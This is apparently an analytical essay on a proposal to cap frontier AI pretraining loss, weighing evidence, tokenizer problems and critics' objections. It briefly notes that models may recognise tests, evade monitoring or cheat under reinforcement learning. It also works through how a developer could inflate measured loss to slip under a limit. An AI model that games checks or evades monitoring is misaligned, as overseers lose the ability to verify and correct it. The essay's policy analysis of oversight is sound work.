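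Pachocki thinks this is urgent because of how quickly models advanced in mathematics. According to KIberblick, solutions to long-open problems began to appear one after another in a single Slack thread soon after OpenAI switched to a model with a loss of around 0.76. He thinks something similar could happen in AI research from 2027, and doubts that alignment and monitoring will improve as quickly. He also expects models with lower loss to recognise tests more often and to be harder to check with current methods. The limit is meant to hold back general ability while the tools for checking it improve.

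Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, points out that the essay does not specify where the first limit should be or when it should take effect. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, still called the essay the most important thing the company had published in a while. Cotra also welcomed the data and called perplexity a natural measure to track and build limits around.

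A limit based on a general measure such as pretraining loss would require much more of developers than the compute thresholds in law do. A developer that passes 10²⁶ operations has to write reports, but one that reached an agreed loss limit would have to stop. Deciding who has to stop may require a better measure than deciding who has to write reports.

### Why the loss started to fall faster

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's pretraining loss. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then about seven times as fast, by 0.156 a year, after a break in February 2026. From a loss of 0.76, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about five months and 0.68 in about six at the new rate, compared with 2.7 and 3.6 years at the old rate. A limit set between 0.68 and 0.70 could therefore affect developers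 within months, or not for years, depending on which rate continues.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the break has a fairly ordinary explanation, which is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then in about March 2026 applied the research it had accumulated to a new base model and quickly scaled it up. If that is right, much of the steep line is OpenAI catching up, and the rate should slow once it has used up the backlog. gw treats this as the default explanation, and it seems the most likely one because the timing fits so closely, but the new models are just as capable either way.

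The philosopher Toby Ord suggested that the curve's shape may be an artefact of measurement. Recent models train on more code, so they might improve more at predicting code than at predicting text in general. OpenAI also acknowledges that its test set is small. Don't Worry About the Vase adds that the figures may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. That change was in 2024, so it could distort the earlier part of the curve but can't easily explain a break in 2026.

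Oddly, general capability indices show no matching break in 2026. METR researchers offered a possible explanation in December, in a note that METR says it reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports. They hypothesize that models differ in how well they use many output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, but a model working through a problem may write thousands of tokens before it answers. Two models could therefore predict each token equally well but differ greatly in how well they build on their own work.

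The opposite mismatch happened earlier. OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. But Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds that progress sped up on three of four capability measures when reasoning models arrived in 2024. Someone tracking only loss would have missed this acceleration.

### What loss misses

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He published the company's loss curve, said he was eager to work on shared measures, and agreed that loss is an excellent research tool. But he objected to basing a limit on it, arguing that loss does not reflect improvements from reinforcement learning, that developers can manipulate it, and that a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

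The first objection is clear from the figures in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news article that lists several models' losses beside their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier advances 16.6 points a year, so this gap equals about 11 months of progress. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 show the same pattern on a smaller scale, with almost the same loss but scores of 130, 133 and 140.

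A limit based on loss does even worse with GPT-4.5, which has the lowest loss in the table but scores 12 points below o3. A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3.

Loss predicts capability better when models have had similar training after pretraining. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 is a reasoning model, and GPT-4.5, which has the lower loss, scores ten points higher. This fits Du and colleagues' finding that models straight out of pretraining got similar exam scores if they had the same loss. But KIberblick notes that Google DeepMind researchers have shown that lower perplexity does not always mean a better model. Pachocki acknowledges the main gap, which is that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity.

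How much would a limit on loss slow progress, then? Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates this from 19 reasoning models whose weights are public. They came out between January 2025 and July 2026 and have between 8 billion and 1 trillion parameters. Ivanov fitted a formula of the form

index score = a + b × loss + c × release date

where a, b and c are constants and the loss is that of the base model, before later training. The constant c shows how much scores rise each year among models with the same loss. It came out at 6.9 points a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so about 52% of the progress would have continued at a fixed loss (the interval is 35% to 75%).

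If the same were true of the leading companies, a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. A 20-point improvement, the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 on Epoch AI's scale, would take 2.9 years instead of 1.5. The extra time could be very valuable to people trying to build better monitoring, but developers couldn't treat a slowdown as the stopping point that Pachocki says he wants.

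The true effect would probably be smaller. Ivanov is unsure whether the result carries over to closed models, especially if a limit left later training and inference compute as the only ways to improve. Developers would then move their best researchers and most of their chips to those methods, which would probably speed up progress at a fixed loss. Some open-weight developers may also have learned from the outputs of stronger closed models, in which case their progress at a fixed loss would be a poor guide to what the leading developers could do alone.

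According to The Rupture Brief, Kaplan warns that scaling up reinforcement learning in place of pretraining "may be a more dangerous path". This is plausible, because reinforcement learning rewards whatever scores well, and a model can sometimes score well by cheating. It also gives models much of their skill at acting independently over many steps. A limit that made developers rely more on reinforcement learning could slow general progress while making the resulting models harder to trust.

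### Different tokenizers and different code

A common limit also requires a loss of 0.70 to mean the same thing at every company, which it currently doesn't. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's tokenizer splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two companies' models predict the same file equally well, each with a total loss of 800. If one company's tokenizer splits the file into 1,000 tokens and the other's splits it into 1,250, the models' average losses per token are 0.80 and 0.64. The second model would fall below a limit of 0.68 although it is no better than the first.

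This is easy to fix by dividing the total loss by the number of characters, which doesn't depend on the tokenizer. OpenAI employees quickly replied that the adjustment was not hard and that they were not yet making a specific proposal. Ivanov used a correction of this kind to compare models from several developers.

The choice of text is a bigger problem. OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own private code, and one company's code may be more repetitive than the other's. Kaplan therefore considers only the slopes of the two curves comparable, not their levels. A shared limit would need a shared test set that no developer had trained on. Ivanov used text written after the cutoff of every model's training data, and an independent body could do the same by collecting new text for each round of measurements. Ivanov's results barely changed between web text, code and a mixture of other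 material, which suggests that the body's choice of text would not affect the results too much.

Developers could still manipulate the result, and a limit would give them a reason to make their models look worse. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it gives zero probability to tokens that do occur, but it could otherwise be very capable.

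A subtler version would be enough to defeat a limit on loss. Suppose a developer takes a model with a loss of 0.67, multiplies the probability of every real token by 0.9, and gives the remaining 10% to a meaningless token that it blocks when people use the model. The loss rises by −ln(0.9), or about 0.105, to 0.775. This moves the loss from below Pachocki's window to well above it without changing the model's useful output.

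Someone who inspected the model would catch a trick this crude. Changes to the training mixture or to the format of the test would be harder to spot, and a developer could make them for legitimate reasons. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on the proposal, expects that a developer could easily raise perplexity while barely harming the abilities it cares about. Davidmanheim agrees that deliberate sabotage would be easy but thinks most other plausible measures would be even easier to manipulate.

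The figures therefore need an outside check. Pachocki wants developers to agree on ways to test models and to look for flaws in each other's safety arguments. But The Rupture Brief notes that neither his essay nor the 30 November essay by Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, names an outside verifier. Kaplan does call for outside evaluators embedded in the companies, and METR's access to Anthropic since October shows that this can work.

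### No list of dangers to go with the numbers

Even an honest and comparable loss figure would not show which abilities to expect. The blog Don't Worry About the Vase quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding critic of AI development, who objects that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. OpenAI matched abilities to losses after it had the models, and Du and colleagues also found their loss threshold for exam scores from finished runs.

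This objection rules out using loss to identify a danger. A biosecurity expert can't tell from a loss of 0.70 whether a model can help a novice make a virus, and so can't use it to decide whether the model needs biological safeguards. The objection is weaker against Pachocki's argument, which also assumes that nobody can predict which capabilities will appear next. On that assumption, there is a reasonable case for making sure that monitoring is good enough before finding out.

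But not knowing the loss at which a dangerous ability will appear also makes the limit hard to set. A limit of 0.70 might stop developers just before the ability appears, or it might hold back useful models for years when they pose no danger. It might also come too late, if the ability has already appeared at 0.73.

Pachocki acknowledges another difficulty: nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach on this code. Suppose this floor is 0.60. A fall from 0.76 to 0.68 then removes half of the avoidable error, because the distance to the floor shrinks from 0.16 to 0.08. If the floor is 0.30, the same fall removes only 17%. The same loss figures could therefore reflect an enormous improvement or a fairly modest one.

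Some critics would prefer to slow AI development in other ways. Stein-Perlman mainly worries that developers would keep discovering better algorithms while they waited at a limit on their models' abilities. When the limit ended, or if someone stole the research, a very large jump in abilities could follow. He prefers caps on compute, and after that, required delays before deployment. A cap on compute restricts experiments as well as large training runs, so it could also slow research. Unlike the thresholds in current law, it would work even if compute were a poor guide to any one model's abilities. Davidmanheim would start by stopping all training until developers had agreed on rules.

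Kaplan wants loss to be one of several measures. According to oaoage, the others would cover a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These relate more directly to what Anthropic says it most wants to avoid, recursive self-improvement without human oversight. They are also harder to measure, as METR found when it spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic trying to estimate the speedup.

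Anthropic had already started publishing figures of this kind. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's AI research its models do, how well its staff can oversee AI agents, and how it divides its compute. The compute figures could be particularly useful alongside a limit on loss, because outsiders could see whether a developer was moving compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

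General measures are most useful when any one of them is enough to trigger a full assessment. For example, a developer could run one whenever a new model's loss is at least 0.02 lower than that of the last model assessed, or its capability index is at least ten points higher. Compared with GPT-4o, o1 would have met only the index condition, while GPT-4.5 would have met both. The large falls in loss during 2026 would have triggered more assessments even if the indices had risen more slowly. Training compute could start the process even earlier, while the model was still being planned.

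A false alarm would then take a few weeks of testing to resolve, so developers could accept sensitive triggers and would gain little by manipulating them. The assessment should include open-ended exploration by experts. If the experts find that a model can help a novice make a virus or break into a well-defended network, the developer still needs a capability threshold to decide which safeguards to add.
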